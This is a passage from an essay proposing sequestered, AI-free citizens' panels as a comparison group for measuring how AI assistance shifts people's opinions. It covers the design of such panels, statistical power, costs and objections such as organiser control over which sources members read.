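Members read only material that humans wrote, and each document comes with a record of its author, date, the tools used to write it and the person who proposed it. Work published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 is fairly safe. For newer facts, the organisers commission papers from authors who keep their drafts and declare any use of AI. Experts answer questions in person, without devices, and members can ask to hear from others.

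This follows the practice of courts and citizens' assemblies. The two groups receive different reading lists, drawn up by committees with opposing views on animals. If both groups reach the same conclusion, the choice of sources probably didn't determine it.

The records depend on the authors' honesty and cover only documents, so an expert who worked out a position with a chatbot last year can still defend it from memory. Mock jurors exposed to news coverage similarly passed on their bias without mentioning the coverage. Where AI contributed to the research, the organisers must either admit that research as a labelled exception or give members an older account of the facts.

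#### Reporting breaches

Each morning, staff ask each panel member individually whether anything about the topic has reached them from outside. The federal model instructions include a similar question for judges to ask. A juror who admits a breach to a judge may be punished, but a panel member who admits one keeps full pay and is not reproached. Staff record what the member learned and who else heard it. If the breach is serious, a reserve replaces the member, and the organisers publish the results both with and without the affected group.

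Courts have often had to rely on luck or a juror's own admission to discover that jurors have done their own research. People probably confess more readily when they face no consequences, but no experiment on jurors appears to have tested this. Panel members also can't report a breach they don't recognise.

#### Measuring opinions

Members privately record their opinions and reasons when they are recruited, when they arrive, on the last day and a month later. Asking mock jurors for an early opinion did not, on average, change the effect of publicity, so these questions should do little harm. But one panel's answers can't show what AI contributed, because two weeks of reading and argument would change some minds anyway.

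The organisers therefore need a second panel, chosen at random from the same volunteers. Its members should live under the same conditions and read the same briefings, but also be allowed to use AI. If the AI-assisted group stayed at home, isolation or fatigue could explain any difference between the panels. Like the experiment on AI-guided reflection, this comparison can measure only the effect of using AI during the deliberations, not the effect AI had already had on members of both panels.

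Comparing a single pair of panels would settle little. Suppose that AI assistance shifts opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, as one open conversation did in the basic income experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting this shift, the organisers would need about 120 people on each side, or five panels of 24. This assumes that members' opinions are independent. If final opinions within each group of twelve had a correlation of only .05, the organisers would need about eight panels on each side.

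The design includes no general warning about AI, because indiscriminate suspicion would itself bias the panel.

### Objections to such a panel

The most obvious objection is the cost. Los Angeles County spent about $10,400 a day on sequestering the Simpson jury, which began as a group of 24. Two weeks at that rate comes to about $146,000, or roughly $300,000 at today's prices. Organisers of a panel would need fewer guards but would have to pay members and experts, so $300,000 is a reasonable first guess. Sixteen panels would then cost around $5 million, which is not much for a government deciding how far to trust AI advice. But Chwalisz and colleagues describe even ordinary assemblies as resource-intensive, slow and hard to scale, so organisers should save this method for a few important questions on which many people are likely to follow AI advice, and use cheap online experiments for the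 rest.

People who volunteer for two weeks without a phone won't be typical, and critics of New York's old rule made a similar complaint about its juries. Chwalisz recommends paying members and providing or paying for childcare and care for elderly relatives, which should help people with practical difficulties but won't attract those who can't bear to be offline. The organisers assign volunteers at random to the two kinds of panel, so the comparison is still fair, but its results may not apply to people who would never have volunteered.

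A panel without AI might also be badly informed. Its members could miss a relevant study or an objection that a chatbot would have raised. If they have grown used to help from chatbots, they may even reason less well than people did before chatbots existed. Chwalisz and colleagues call this loss of skill plausible but not yet established. Groups shielded from outside pressure can also persist in foolish ideas, because nobody who knows better is competing with them.

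A panel used for comparison doesn't have to be wiser than the AI. When they disagree, people have a reason to look for a mistake on either side, and the panel's written reasons help them find it. If the panel overlooked a crucial study, critics can point it out, and members can reconsider once they see the AI-made material in the second stage. But if lack of practice weakened the members' reasoning throughout, the written record might not reveal it.

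The hardest objection is that whoever picks the sources controls the panel. Members who can't look anything up depend on their organisers more than ordinary citizens depend on any one chatbot. Someone who wanted a particular result could get it by choosing which experts to invite and which objections to leave out. Publishing the sources, letting members call their own experts and giving the two groups different reading lists all make this harder, but they work less well against an assumption that everyone involved shares. Barnes expected that even careful attempts to keep AI truthful would tend to lock in people's existing biases, and the same could happen with a reading list. If both committees had spent years using the same few chatbots, they might leave out the same question without noticing. Publishing the sources would then help only if an outsider noticed the omission.
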